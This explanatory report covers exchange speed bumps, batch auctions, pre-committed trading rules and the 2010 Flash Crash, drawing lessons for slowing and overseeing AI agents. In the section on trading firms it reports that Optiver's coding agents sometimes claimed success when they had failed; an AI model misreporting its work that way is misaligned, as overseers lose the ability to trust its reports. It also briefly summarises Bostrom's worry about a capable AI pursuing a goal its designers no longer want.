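The German derivatives exchange Eurex introduced a similar delay in June 2019, set at three milliseconds for options on French shares. The futures industry association FIA (2019) reported that traders had complained that such schemes add complexity and make it harder for customers to understand how their orders are filled. Eurex had extended the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

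*Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) found that the gap between quoted prices on Eurex narrowed by 15.9%, but the spread that traders actually paid fell by only 0.6%. Many of the options also trade on Euronext, a rival exchange with no delay. Quoted spreads for these options narrowed by 8.5% on Eurex and by 7.2% on Euronext. Spreads did not improve for options that traded only on Eurex, even though the delay applied to them too. Le Moign suggests that competition between the two exchanges may have spread the benefit. That is possible, but something unrelated that improved trading in the shared options would have produced the same pattern.

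Design details can easily defeat the purpose of a delay, as happened at the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha. In 2015 it added a random delay of one to three milliseconds, but traders could in effect buy a head start, because those who paid a fee and posted orders above a minimum size avoided the delay. Chen and colleagues, in a study summarised by Le Moign, found that spreads widened by 0.006 percentage points.

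### What the remedies cost

*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) stresses that batching makes everyone wait, including traders for whom waiting is expensive, and that they cannot be sure of a trade until the auction is over. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, a quarter of the time a person needs to press a button. Human investors would not notice this delay, but it would affect a program that has just bought shares and is trying to offset the risk on another exchange.

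Traders can also go elsewhere. After Eurex added its delay, Le Moign's indirect measure of high-frequency trading fell there and rose on Euronext, although the two exchanges' shares of total volume stayed about the same. IEX has been an exchange for ten years and handles a little over 4% of US share trading. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not adopted frequent batch auctions. They have little reason to, since they earn fees on volume, and volume in Taiwan rose when the auctions ended. A regulator could remove traders' incentive to move by imposing the same rule on every exchange at once, but none has.

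Europe is a partial exception. Several exchanges there run short auctions throughout the day, and ESMA figures published in April 2026 show that these auctions gained business between 2022 and 2025 while ordinary continuous trading lost it. The auctions let investors avoid the race to be first, but that race continues on the continuous markets. The auctions still depend on those markets for their prices, because they match orders at a price between the best bid and ask there.

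A fixed deadline encourages traders to game the timing of their orders. Roth and Ockenfels found in 2002 that bidders on eBay, where auctions ended at a set time, bid at the last minute far more often than on Amazon, where a late bid extended the auction. Some eBay bidders waited to hide their interest from rivals, but traders have no need to do this when nobody can see the orders. Waiting still lets a trader use the latest news, so orders would bunch up just before each deadline. Cboe's European auctions end at a random moment within a tenth of a second, so a trader who waits too long may miss the auction.

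These measures do little about crashes. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) concludes from a mathematical model that batching would make prices noticeably more stable only if auctions took place about once an hour.

### Slowing AI agents

Rate limits are the most common way to slow AI agents today. OpenAI and Anthropic limit how many requests and how much text a customer can send to their models each minute. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, by default lets a logged-in user's programs make up to 5,000 requests an hour. These limits keep servers from being overloaded and stop an agent from trying every seat in a stadium at once, although someone with a hundred accounts can make a hundred times as many requests. Rate limits do not reduce the reward for being first, because a ticket bot needs only one request if it arrives before the others.

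Batching removes the reward for being first. CoW Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading system, groups orders and settles them together at uniform prices, so bots gain nothing by jumping ahead of a user's trade. A ticket seller that wants to keep its prices fixed could also batch requests and draw lots among them. The "batch" services from OpenAI and Anthropic are less like the batching proposed in finance, since they only offer a discount to customers who can wait up to a day for their answers.

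The organizer of a lottery has to know who is entering. The US government used a lottery to allocate 85,000 skilled-worker visas a year, and for the 2024 fiscal year it received about 781,000 registrations. More than half of the eligible ones were for people registered more than once. The next year officials drew from a list of people instead of registrations, and the number of registrations fell to about 480,000. AI agents can fill in forms at almost no cost, so a lottery open to them without an identity check would reward whoever created the most accounts.

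A longer interval also gives agents more time to think. If a rental site collects applications for a day, reacting in a millisecond doesn't help, but an agent that can study 5,000 listings in that day still has a large advantage over a person who can study ten.

Minimum waits are a different safeguard, meant to give someone time to object. If an iPhone has theft protection on, anyone who tries to change the account password away from a familiar place must wait an hour and then pass a second face or fingerprint scan. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay suspected fraudulent payments by up to an extra 72 hours. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that long-running AI agents could pause periodically until a person reauthorizes them.

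These waits work when the person under threat can use the time and the attacker cannot avoid the delay. IEX's delay works the same way, since every order must go through the coil. A wait built into the agent is much weaker. An AI company can slow down its own customers, but an attacker can run a freely downloadable model on a private machine with no delay, in which case the rule slows only the defenders who obey it.

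Security updates are the clearest case of a delay that backfires. Suppose attackers need 12 hours to turn a published fix into a working attack. An agent that installs the fix within two hours keeps its machine safe. If a rule makes it wait 24 hours for approval, the machine is exposed for 12 hours. Delay also does harm when an agent needs to cancel a stolen password, because the thief can use the password until it is cancelled.

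Eurex delayed traders who accepted an offer but not those who withdrew one. An equivalent rule for AI agents would delay payments, deletions and new permissions, but let agents revoke access or disconnect a machine at once. This exemption needs limits, because an attacker who controls the agent could use it to lock out the real owners. The exemption is safest for actions that a person can quickly undo.

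Software installation shows how hard it can be to decide which releases to delay. In September 2025 pnpm, a tool that programmers and their AI agents use to install shared code, added an optional minimum age for new releases. The wait helps because other users often discover malicious releases within hours. But a new release may also be an urgent security fix, so pnpm lets users exempt specific packages. If an attacker takes over an exempt package, the malicious release also skips the wait.

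## Deciding in advance what to do

Auctions and delays change the value of speed, but they don't give a fast program time for analysis. Trading firms therefore rely on pre-committed strategies, which are rules they set before an event. Researchers spend weeks studying past data and running simulations, then turn what they learn into a rule that a machine applies.

### Weeks of study, a microsecond of arithmetic

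Firms guard their rules closely, so much of what outsiders know comes from interviews. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2018), in *Material Signals*, drew on interviews with 194 market participants, 54 of them high-frequency traders, to find out which signals their programs use. A signal is a pattern in the incoming data that prompts a program to place or cancel an order. He found four kinds in wide use in US share trading:

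- a move in share-index futures, which usually comes slightly before the move in the shares;
- a change in the share's own order book, such as buyers starting to outnumber sellers;
- a trade in the same share, or a change in its order book, on another exchange;
- a move in something related, such as Citibank's shares for a program that trades Bank of America's.

One trader told MacKenzie that these four signals were "about 99% of everything". Some firms also trade on machine-readable news, but news is very rare on a scale of microseconds. The traders didn't reveal their best methods, but their general descriptions suggested that most of the secrets concern how to use the same four signals better.

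Programs usually combine the signals with what is essentially a linear regression, which multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results to predict the next price. Suppose the futures have risen by the equivalent of 2 cents on a share. The share itself is up 1 cent on another exchange, and a related share is up 1 cent. Buyers account for 70% of the waiting orders and sellers for 30%, an imbalance of 0.4. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 1, the predicted rise is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4, or 2 cents. The calculation takes four multiplications and three additions, which a chip can finish in well under a microsecond.

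Nearly all the work goes into choosing the weights. Researchers fit the equation to past trading, test it on days they left out of the fit, and simulate what the program would have earned after fees and delays. McMurray reports in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* that firms use many graphics chips to build their models, with methods that include linear regression on a massive scale.

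The firm also decides in advance how strong a prediction must be before the program acts. According to MacKenzie, accepting an existing offer normally costs at least a cent a share more than posting a new one and waiting. A program that specialises in accepting offers therefore needs a strong signal, such as a sudden jump of four price steps in the E-mini.

### A market maker's program, step by step

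A typical market-making program repeats the same steps all day:

1. **Read the signals.** Exchanges send a message for each change to the order book, because sending the whole book would take too long. The program uses the messages to maintain its own copy, and often merges copies from several exchanges.
2. **Estimate the value.** It applies the weights to the signals and adjusts the current price by the predicted change.
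3. **Set quotes.** It posts an offer to buy below the estimate and an offer to sell above it, and shifts both if it already holds too much or too little.
4. **Cancel.** When a signal makes an offer stale, it withdraws the offer and posts a new one. One market maker told MacKenzie that the firm's need for speed was almost always defensive.
5. **Hedge.** If it has just bought $50,000 of shares, it may sell $50,000 of an index fund, so that a fall in the whole market costs it little.
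6. **Stop at an inventory limit.** If its holding reaches, say, 5,000 shares, it withdraws its offers to buy and only sells until the holding shrinks.

People chose every number in these steps before the market opened, or chose the procedure that updates it.

### A rule for setting quotes

Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, derived a well-known rule for the third step:

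r = s − qγσ²(T−t)

- r is the reservation price, around which the trader centres its quotes.
- s is the mid-price, halfway between the best bid and the best ask.
- q is the number of shares the trader holds, which is negative if it has sold shares it doesn't own.
- γ (gamma) measures how much the trader dislikes risk.
- σ (sigma) is volatility, the typical size of a price move over one unit of time, such as a day.
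- T−t is the time left until the trader adds up its profits, in the same units.

If s = 100, q = 10, γ = 0.01, σ = 2 and T−t = 0.5, the adjustment is 10 × 0.01 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so r = 99.80.

The adjustment reflects the risk of holding shares. In the model, a holding of q shares carries a risk charge of ½γσ²(T−t)q², which is 0.01q² here. The charge is 1.00 for ten shares, 1.21 for eleven and 0.81 for nine. Buying an eleventh share would increase the charge by 0.21, so the trader should pay no more than 99.79 for it. Selling one share would reduce the charge by 0.19, so the trader should accept anything above 99.81. The reservation price is the midpoint of these two prices, 99.80.

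A second formula sets the gap between the quotes at γσ²(T−t) + (2/γ)ln(1 + γ/k), where k measures how quickly incoming orders become less frequent as a quote moves away from the mid-price. With k = 1.5, the value in Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, the gap is about 1.35. The trader bids 99.13 and asks 100.47, whereas it would bid 99.33 and ask 100.67 if it held no shares. Under the model's assumptions about incoming orders, lowering both quotes by 20 cents makes its next trade nearly twice as likely to be a sale as a purchase. A trader that holds too many shares therefore lowers its prices and reduces its holdings without having to make a new decision.

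Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations with the same γ and compared the rule with one that always centred its quotes on the mid-price. The rule earned almost the same average profit, 68.6 against 68.8, but the standard deviation of its profit was lower, at 8.7 against 12.8. The simulated market obeyed the model's assumptions, so the results show only how the rule performs when those assumptions hold.

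### Ordinary orders are commitments too

Investors who have never written a program also decide in advance what to do. A limit order to buy at 49.90 commits the investor to buy at that price from anyone who wants to sell, for whatever reason, until the order expires or the investor cancels it. With a stop-loss order, the investor tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen trigger. An investor may place one on Monday and be asleep when it takes effect on Thursday.

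Orders that are sensible individually can do damage in combination. Suppose a share last traded at 50.00, and buyers are waiting for 1,000 shares at 49.90, another 1,000 at 49.80 and so on down in ten-cent steps. Five investors have stop-loss orders for 2,000 shares each, with triggers at 49.80, 49.60, 49.40, 49.20 and 49.00. Someone then sells 2,000 shares, which uses up the buyers at 49.90 and 49.80. The trade at 49.80 triggers the first stop-loss order, which uses up the next two steps and triggers the second at 49.60. By the time the fifth order has sold, the price is 48.80. The original sale alone would have lowered the price by 0.20, but with the stop-loss orders the price fell by 1.20, although nobody had learned anything new about the company.

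The economist Carol Osler found in 2005 that exchange rates moved unusually fast once they reached levels where stop-loss orders clustered. An investor placing a stop-loss order can set a lowest acceptable price as well as a trigger price, but may then be left holding the shares while the price keeps falling. The NYSE stopped accepting stop orders in 2016, though brokers can still hold them on their own computers and send an ordinary order when the price reaches the trigger.

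### When the assumption fails

The central weakness of a pre-committed strategy is that the rule keeps running after the assumption behind it has failed. Avellaneda and Stoikov's rule assumes that volatility is constant. Suppose a firm sets σ at 2, and the market then becomes three times as volatile. Because the formula squares σ, the adjustment should increase ninefold, from 0.20 to 1.80, and the firm should centre its quotes on 98.20. The program keeps centring them on 99.80 and reports no error, because it is still applying the formula correctly to the σ it was given.

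The rule also assumes that the trader has no view on where the price is heading. In a long fall, the program follows the price down and may keep buying from people who are right to sell. The inventory limit limits the losses, but only after the program has bought all the shares it is allowed to hold.

Other traders can deliberately make a program's assumptions false. A program that raises its estimate when buyers outnumber sellers is only reliable if the people posting those orders want to trade. In spoofing, a trader posts buy orders without meaning to trade, waits for programs to raise their prices, sells to them and cancels the fake orders. Spoofing can lead to prison in the United States, but MacKenzie notes that there are also legal ways to exploit predictable programs. Some firms use machine learning to detect how a rival's program usually responds to a signal, and trade on that pattern.

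A false report can have a similar effect. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes an April 2025 post from an account with about 1,100 followers that said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then lost that gain before the White House denied the story. The AFM presents this as a feedback loop among trading models, but it doesn't separate their trades from those of people who believed the post, so it's unclear how much of the swing the models caused.

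In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses the crash of 6 May 2010, when a program sold at a pace tied to trading volume. This rule assumed that high volume means the market can absorb more sales. Bostrom argues that sensible professionals can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following it when the assumption is false. He also points out that an automatic pause, another rule fixed in advance, helped end the crash, and that people could not have stepped in quickly enough.

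Bostrom uses the crash to introduce a worry about much more capable systems, which might pursue a goal exactly as written when it no longer matches what the designers wanted. The selling program could not detect that its assumption had failed, whereas a superintelligence might understand that its designers had meant something else. Bostrom worries that this understanding would give it no reason to stop. Better checks can help when a program cannot detect a failed assumption, but the trading record provides little evidence about the problem Bostrom describes.

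### Simple enough to be fast, rich enough to notice

A firm could remedy this by making the rule check more things before it acts, but every check takes time. The typical winner in the London races was 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, so a firm that added a 10-microsecond check would lose many races it now wins.

A more flexible model won't necessarily detect trouble either. The AFM points out that markets under stress depart from the historical patterns that firms use to train their models. Flexible models can also fail in new ways. *AI in Trading* (2026), from FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets, gives a hypothetical example of a market-making program that learns from its own results. The program wrongly treats a price move caused by its own trades as a signal, trades more, and pushes the price further.

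Firms deal with the trade-off by dividing the work between fast and slow systems. In another FMSB example, a currency dealer uses large language models to turn news and analyst reports into signals. The language models are slow, so the dealer keeps them several steps away from clients and trading venues. Faster models combine these signals with market data, and algorithms set the prices, subject to limits imposed from outside the strategy. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, describes a similar arrangement in which AI agents watch for assumptions that no longer hold and recommend to people what to change.

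The slow layer can still respond far too late, because a fast program can react hundreds of thousands of times while an agent takes one step. The fast program therefore needs a crude check of its own, such as withdrawing every quote if the price moves more than 1% in a second. The check takes one comparison and doesn't require the program to identify what went wrong. It will sometimes stop the program for no good reason, so the firm has to decide beforehand how much business it is willing to lose that way.

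### What trading firms do with AI agents

Trading firms in 2026 appear to keep AI agents mostly away from live orders. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which financial firms described 836 uses of AI. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the uses involved agents, mostly for internal work. The survey probably missed many of the industry's most advanced firms, since a third of the respondents had ten or fewer staff and only eight were from the Netherlands, where several large high-frequency firms are based.

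FMSB spoke to practitioners at its member firms and likewise understood that nobody was using generative AI directly in trading. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech in June, Breeden (2026) said that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so the speech is not independent evidence. In November, traders told St. Clair (2026), for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents was one reason their jobs were safe for now, though traders have an interest in believing this.

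Firms are more open about research and coding. Optiver's *Engineering the Agentic SDLC* describes how the trading firm uses agents to write software that logs in to a new exchange and maintains the connection. Optiver says this cut the engineering effort by 85%. The agents sometimes reported success when they had failed, so the firm now relies on its own code, not the agents, to check whether the software builds, passes its tests and works in a trial outside the live market.

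Robinson (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* that Bridgewater's agents suggest research questions, and that Two Sigma keeps a register of each agent's owner, purpose and tools. At Citadel Securities, agents look for internal projects heading for trouble. In a test on past records, 18% of the apparently healthy projects that the system flagged ran into difficulty within three months, compared with 10% of those it didn't flag.

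Keeping agents away from live orders is only a partial safeguard if the firm handles those orders with software the agents wrote. Any mistake in that software that the tests missed can repeat at machine speed.

### Agents that reason as they act

A general AI agent usually works out each step as it reaches it. It can notice that an invoice has an extra zero or that a customer's message makes no sense, even if nobody wrote a rule for either case. But it is slower than a fixed program and may decide the same case differently on different days.

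Competition on speed and the cost of reasoning would both push fast AI agents towards precomputed rules. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a decision that takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning costs three cents. A million such decisions a day would cost $30,000, while a small program could make them for almost nothing. Oversight is another reason to use rules, because a reviewer can read one rule before it goes into use but cannot read a million chains of reasoning.

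Suppose an online shop's agent studies a year of refund requests and writes a program that immediately approves any refund under $50. The rule depends on most requests being honest. Then someone posts instructions for falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, and many customers copy the wording. An agent reading each request might notice that the wording is identical, but the program approves every one under $50.

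The shop can use a crude check like the market maker's. It writes the assumption down as a number and has the program stop paying and alert a person if requests exceed 4% of the day's orders. The check takes almost no resources to run, but it covers only the assumption that someone thought to write down, so a fraudster who keeps total requests at 3% will still get paid.

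## How fast trading programs fail together: the crash of 6 May 2010

A limit like the one on refunds protects one program against one failed assumption, but it does not address how programs that each work correctly affect each other. The best-documented example of such effects is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large American companies was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its previous close. Investigators did not trace the crash to any malfunctioning program.

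### Thirteen minutes down

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets. Investors began the day worried about Greece's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the value of orders waiting to buy E-mini futures had fallen from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund group started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The seller was Waddell & Reed, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. The firm set its program to target 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no minimum price or duration for the sale.

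The order produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year, though Nautilus calls it "basically unremarkable". The same firm had made a sale of this size within the previous twelve months, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes for the program used on 6 May.

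At first, high-frequency traders were among the buyers. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 contracts, and over the next three minutes they sold about 2,000. The mutual fund's program was still selling too, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.

With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders mostly passed contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, which ended the fall in futures.

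### The worst prices came later

Shares had fallen along with the futures. Firms that trade on price gaps between Chicago and New York had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, or funds that hold them. This moved some of the selling pressure from the futures to the shares.

Many share-trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after unusually large price moves, so that someone could check whether the data were right. On 6 May many of these systems stopped at about the same time. Some firms resumed trading with wider spreads, and others stayed out of the market.

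For some shares, the only offers left were stub quotes, which market makers posted to meet a formal duty to keep offers open. These were offers to buy at a cent or sell at around $100,000, and the market makers never expected anyone to accept them. A program that sends an order to sell at the best available price cannot distinguish a stub quote from a serious offer. Nautilus reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from roughly $30 to one cent in seven seconds, while some Apple shares sold for nearly $100,000. Stop-loss orders from ordinary investors added to the selling.

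Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. However, more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most of the extreme trades took place after the futures had begun to recover. By 3:08, most prices were back near where they had started.

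### Volume without buyers

The mutual fund's program assumed that heavy trading meant many interested buyers, as it usually does. But a contract that passes through ten fast traders in a few seconds adds ten to the volume without reaching a buyer who intends to keep it.

Suppose the program sells 100 contracts in one minute, and each changes hands five times in all before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Those trades add 500 to the volume, so at 9% of volume, the program sells another 45 in the next minute. If each contract changes hands 20 times, the trades add 2,000 and the program sells another 180. Each round of selling is larger than the last if contracts change hands more than about eleven times (1/0.09), even if no other contracts trade.

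The real market included a lot of other trading, so this calculation shows only how the feedback could work. But trading 27,000 contracts to acquire 200 suggests that contracts were changing hands many times in the final seconds.

### The fast traders did what they usually did

Kirilenko and colleagues had data on every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They used behaviour on the three earlier days alone to identify 16 high-frequency traders and a slower group they called "market makers". Accounts in both groups had ended those days with positions averaging no more than 5% of their trading volume. Each account kept its label for 6 May, so a trader that behaved strangely in the crash stayed in the sample.

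The researchers then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and tested whether that relationship changed while prices were falling. For the high-frequency traders, only one of more than twenty coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount, about as many as chance alone would produce. The relationship did change for the market makers, who traded more slowly. The test covered only 13 minutes, so it could have missed a modest shift among the high-frequency traders, but it was sensitive enough to detect the market makers' shift. The official account drew partly on an early version of this study, so the two are not independent.

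On all four days, the high-frequency traders' combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers' below 1,500. During the fall, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 34,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the two groups would only have held a fraction of that difference.

Trading programs can make a crash worse without changing their behaviour, because the same rule has different effects in different markets. For example, ten programs might each start selling once they hold 300 contracts. On a quiet day, a pension fund buys those contracts a minute later and the price barely moves. If no such buyer appears, all ten programs reach their limits at about the same time and start selling the 3,000 contracts they bought. Each limit is prudent because it keeps one bad afternoon from ruining the firm, but together the limits create a new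 wave of selling. The high-frequency traders did something similar on a smaller scale when they sold their 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause.

### The dispute over causes

The official account starts with a large, careless selling program in a market that was already short of buyers. CME, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, objected that the program had stayed below 9% of volume and had sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The regulators' figures support the second point. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 after the pause, yet the price recovered. The order alone cannot have been enough to cause the crash. It pushed the price down while few buyers were willing to hold contracts for long, and the market absorbed the rest of the order once such buyers returned.

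Accounts also differ on how aggressively the program sold. The data firm Nanex argued that it never accepted a waiting offer to buy and only posted its own offers to sell, which would make it a patient seller. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which execute at whatever price is available.

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) argues that the links between markets broke when the traders who normally keep prices aligned across exchanges stopped doing so. The seller then had to rely on whatever buyers were in Chicago. According to the researchers' own summary for INSEAD Knowledge, share prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and the first shares to show the break were the first to crash. This fits the official account, in which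 selling spread from futures to shares. Shares absorbed part of the selling pressure until the link failed, after which the futures market had to absorb all of it.

Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. The order of events is suggestive too, but not conclusive, because the same stress could have driven off the arbitrage traders first and the remaining buyers a moment later. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, published by the CFA Institute, Ananth Madhavan separately found that fragmentation helped explain which securities had the most extreme price moves.

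In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. His program posted large sell orders slightly above the market price and kept moving them so that nobody could accept them. On 6 May these orders were worth between $170 million and $200 million, and at times they made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

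Sarao therefore clearly deceived other traders, but the role of his deception in the crash is in doubt. His program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used the same method on many days when no crash followed. The false orders may have scared off some buyers earlier in the afternoon, but it is hard to see how they could have done more.

Some critics blame the fast traders' demand for immediacy, their habit of taking other people's offers at once instead of posting their own and waiting. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did 55% of the selling into buy orders in the last 100 contracts traded before a price fell, compared with 34% of all selling into existing buy orders. In a calm market, this makes the price change a moment sooner. In a crash, it removes the remaining buyers at each price, and slower market makers learn that any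 offer they post will probably lose money. That gives them a good reason to leave, although the data cannot show how many left because of it.

The intermediaries' limited capacity is the best-supported part of the explanation, because the evidence for it comes from traders' actual holdings. Someone wanted to sell far more than the intermediaries would hold, and faster than longer-term buyers arrived. Fragmentation and immediacy plausibly made this worse, but nobody has established by how much.

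### Was speed to blame?

A much deeper crash happened on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. People on trading floors still handled most orders then. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that sells more futures the further prices fall. A computer worked out how much to sell, and people placed the orders. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, which helped to lower prices and so triggered more sales. The loop in 2010 was much the same, except that trading volume triggered the sales instead of price.

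The program that started the crash was not especially fast, even for 2010. It adjusted its pace from minute to minute, and a few people with telephones could have sold as much in 20 minutes. High-frequency traders also did not invent the practice of passing contracts around. In the 1990s, economists described currency dealers passing unwanted positions to one another and called it the hot potato.

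Faster trading meant more trades and less time to respond. High-frequency traders alone made nearly 400 trades a second in the final 14 seconds, assuming the day's average of about five contracts a trade. In 1987 the authorities had a night to think, and the next morning the Federal Reserve promised to support the financial system. The steep part of the 2010 fall lasted four and a half minutes.

### Crashes that last a second

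Very short crashes seem to be better evidence against speed, because they are over before a person can take part. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of a paper they published in 2013, they counted 18,520 of them, or about 14 per trading day. They argue that the market behaves differently at time scales too short for people to react, and that extreme moves then become common. In their model, many programs choose among a small number of strategies, so large numbers of them often buy or sell together.

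However, the short duration of a price move does not show that programs were reacting to each other, because one large order can use up a thin order book in milliseconds, even if a person typed it. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) builds on earlier research that attributed 60% of such moves in 2007 and 2008 to single large orders.

Henrichs and colleagues looked for price changes of more than 0.8%, all in one direction, over more than ten trades and less than 1.5 seconds. In 100 heavily traded US shares, they found 526 such changes in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. However, 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day in January, when traders who had bet against certain companies were rushing to buy shares back, so the increase is weak evidence of a trend. The largest jumps tended to come with the smallest trading volumes, and spreads were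 widening beforehand. Most events came just after the main session opened or closed.

This suggests that a shortage of waiting orders was the main cause. The researchers also suggest that it does not matter whether people or programs are responsible, but they could not test that because their data do not identify the traders. If high-frequency traders did much of the cancelling that emptied the order book, speed would still be part of the cause.

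The best test is *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018), which used Nasdaq records that identify the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 2008 and 2009. The details are in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), the doctoral thesis of co-author Konstantin Sokolov. The researchers divided trading in 40 large companies' shares into ten-second intervals and selected the 0.1% with the most extreme price moves, after allowing for moves in the whole market. The average price move in these 45,200 intervals was just under half a percent.

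On average in these intervals, the fast firms traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move by taking others' offers, and 2,539 shares against it through their own posted offers. This left them trading a net 243 shares against the move. On balance, they traded more heavily against larger moves than smaller ones, and there was little sign that they had started any of these moves.

The average doesn't show that the fast firms behaved differently depending on how many stocks made extreme moves at once. When only one stock did, the firms traded 1,296 shares against the move. When two did, this effect was about zero, and with three or more, the firms pushed prices further in the direction they were already going. Over half of the extreme moves happened at the same time as at least one other.

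Sokolov offers a plausible reason. By a rough estimate, the fast firms together stood to lose $936 in the next ten seconds when one share was moving sharply, and over $5,000 when more than ten were. The firms' risk controls would then make them cut back, and they cut back more on offering to trade than on taking other people's offers. So fast traders tend to steady the market when trouble is confined to one share, but stop when it is widespread, as it was on 6 May.

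A different time window can reverse part of this finding. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme moves over 1.5 seconds. Both results may be right, because a firm that sells during the first second of a fall and buys during the next nine makes the crash worse over the first second but milder over the full ten. Someone setting a safeguard has to decide which window matters, and the shorter one matters to an investor whose stop-loss order goes off in the first second.

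### The Treasury market in October 2014

There was a large seller to point to in the crash of 6 May 2010, but nobody found one for the sudden move in US government bonds on 15 October 2014. At 9:33 that morning, the yield on ten-year bonds was 2.02%. It fell to 1.86% over the next six minutes and was back at 1.99% by 9:45. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so prices had jumped and then mostly fallen back. Since 1998, yields had moved further in a day only three times, each time after major policy news. The only notable news this time was a slightly weak report on retail sales, published an hour before the move.

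*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC, reconstructs that morning's trading from order records and finds no single cause for the price move. No exceptionally large trade set it off, and stop-loss orders played very little part. Volume was six to ten times its usual level, while the orders waiting to be filled had shrunk to about a fifth of their usual level.

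Banks protected themselves by widening their spreads, and for short periods they offered almost no bonds for sale. The automated trading firms kept their spreads narrow but protected themselves by offering much smaller amounts, so a buyer would have seen a nearly normal price but found very little available at it.

The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents such firms, stressed in its *FIA PTG Statement on the Joint Staff Report* (2015) that they had kept supplying liquidity throughout. That is true of some of their programs, but the five agencies found that another, equally important set was buying aggressively as the price rose and adding to its positions instead of offsetting earlier trades. While prices were rising, firms trading with themselves accounted for almost 15% of trading in ten-year bonds, compared with under 6% on the agencies' comparison days. A firm can trade with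 itself when it runs several programs that don't coordinate.

Programs can also affect each other through the machines they share. Around 9:34, a few firms cancelled so many orders that the futures exchange's computers slowed down. The cancelled orders were too far from the market price to affect trading directly, but some programs change their behaviour when the exchange's response time jumps. The agencies could not establish whether the slowdown contributed to the swing.

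The reversal is just as odd. The futures exchange shows traders only the ten best prices on each side. At about 9:39 the rising price brought some large sell orders within that range, and the price turned without ever reaching most of them. Traders seeing those orders may have been enough to cause the reversal.

### Every program passed its own test

A reviewer inspecting the programs on 5 May 2010, the day before the crash, would have found little to object to. The mutual fund's program hit its volume target, though the reviewer might have asked for a price limit. Position limits kept the high-frequency firms solvent, and it was sensible for the share-trading systems to stop when prices looked wrong.

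Testing each program on past data would not have revealed how the programs could fail together. Recorded prices do not move when a simulated program sells, and the other programs in the record do not react to it. A firm can simulate those reactions, but it has to guess its rivals' rules, which they keep secret. A company that tests AI agents one at a time also misses problems caused by the agents' reactions to each other, whether or not the agents are prone to herding (making the same choice at the same time).

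Explanations of the 2010 crash came too late to help. The official account took nearly five months, the charges against Sarao took almost five years, and economists were still publishing new explanations nine years later. The agencies that studied the Treasury swing took 271 days to report on a twelve-minute event, and they called their findings preliminary.

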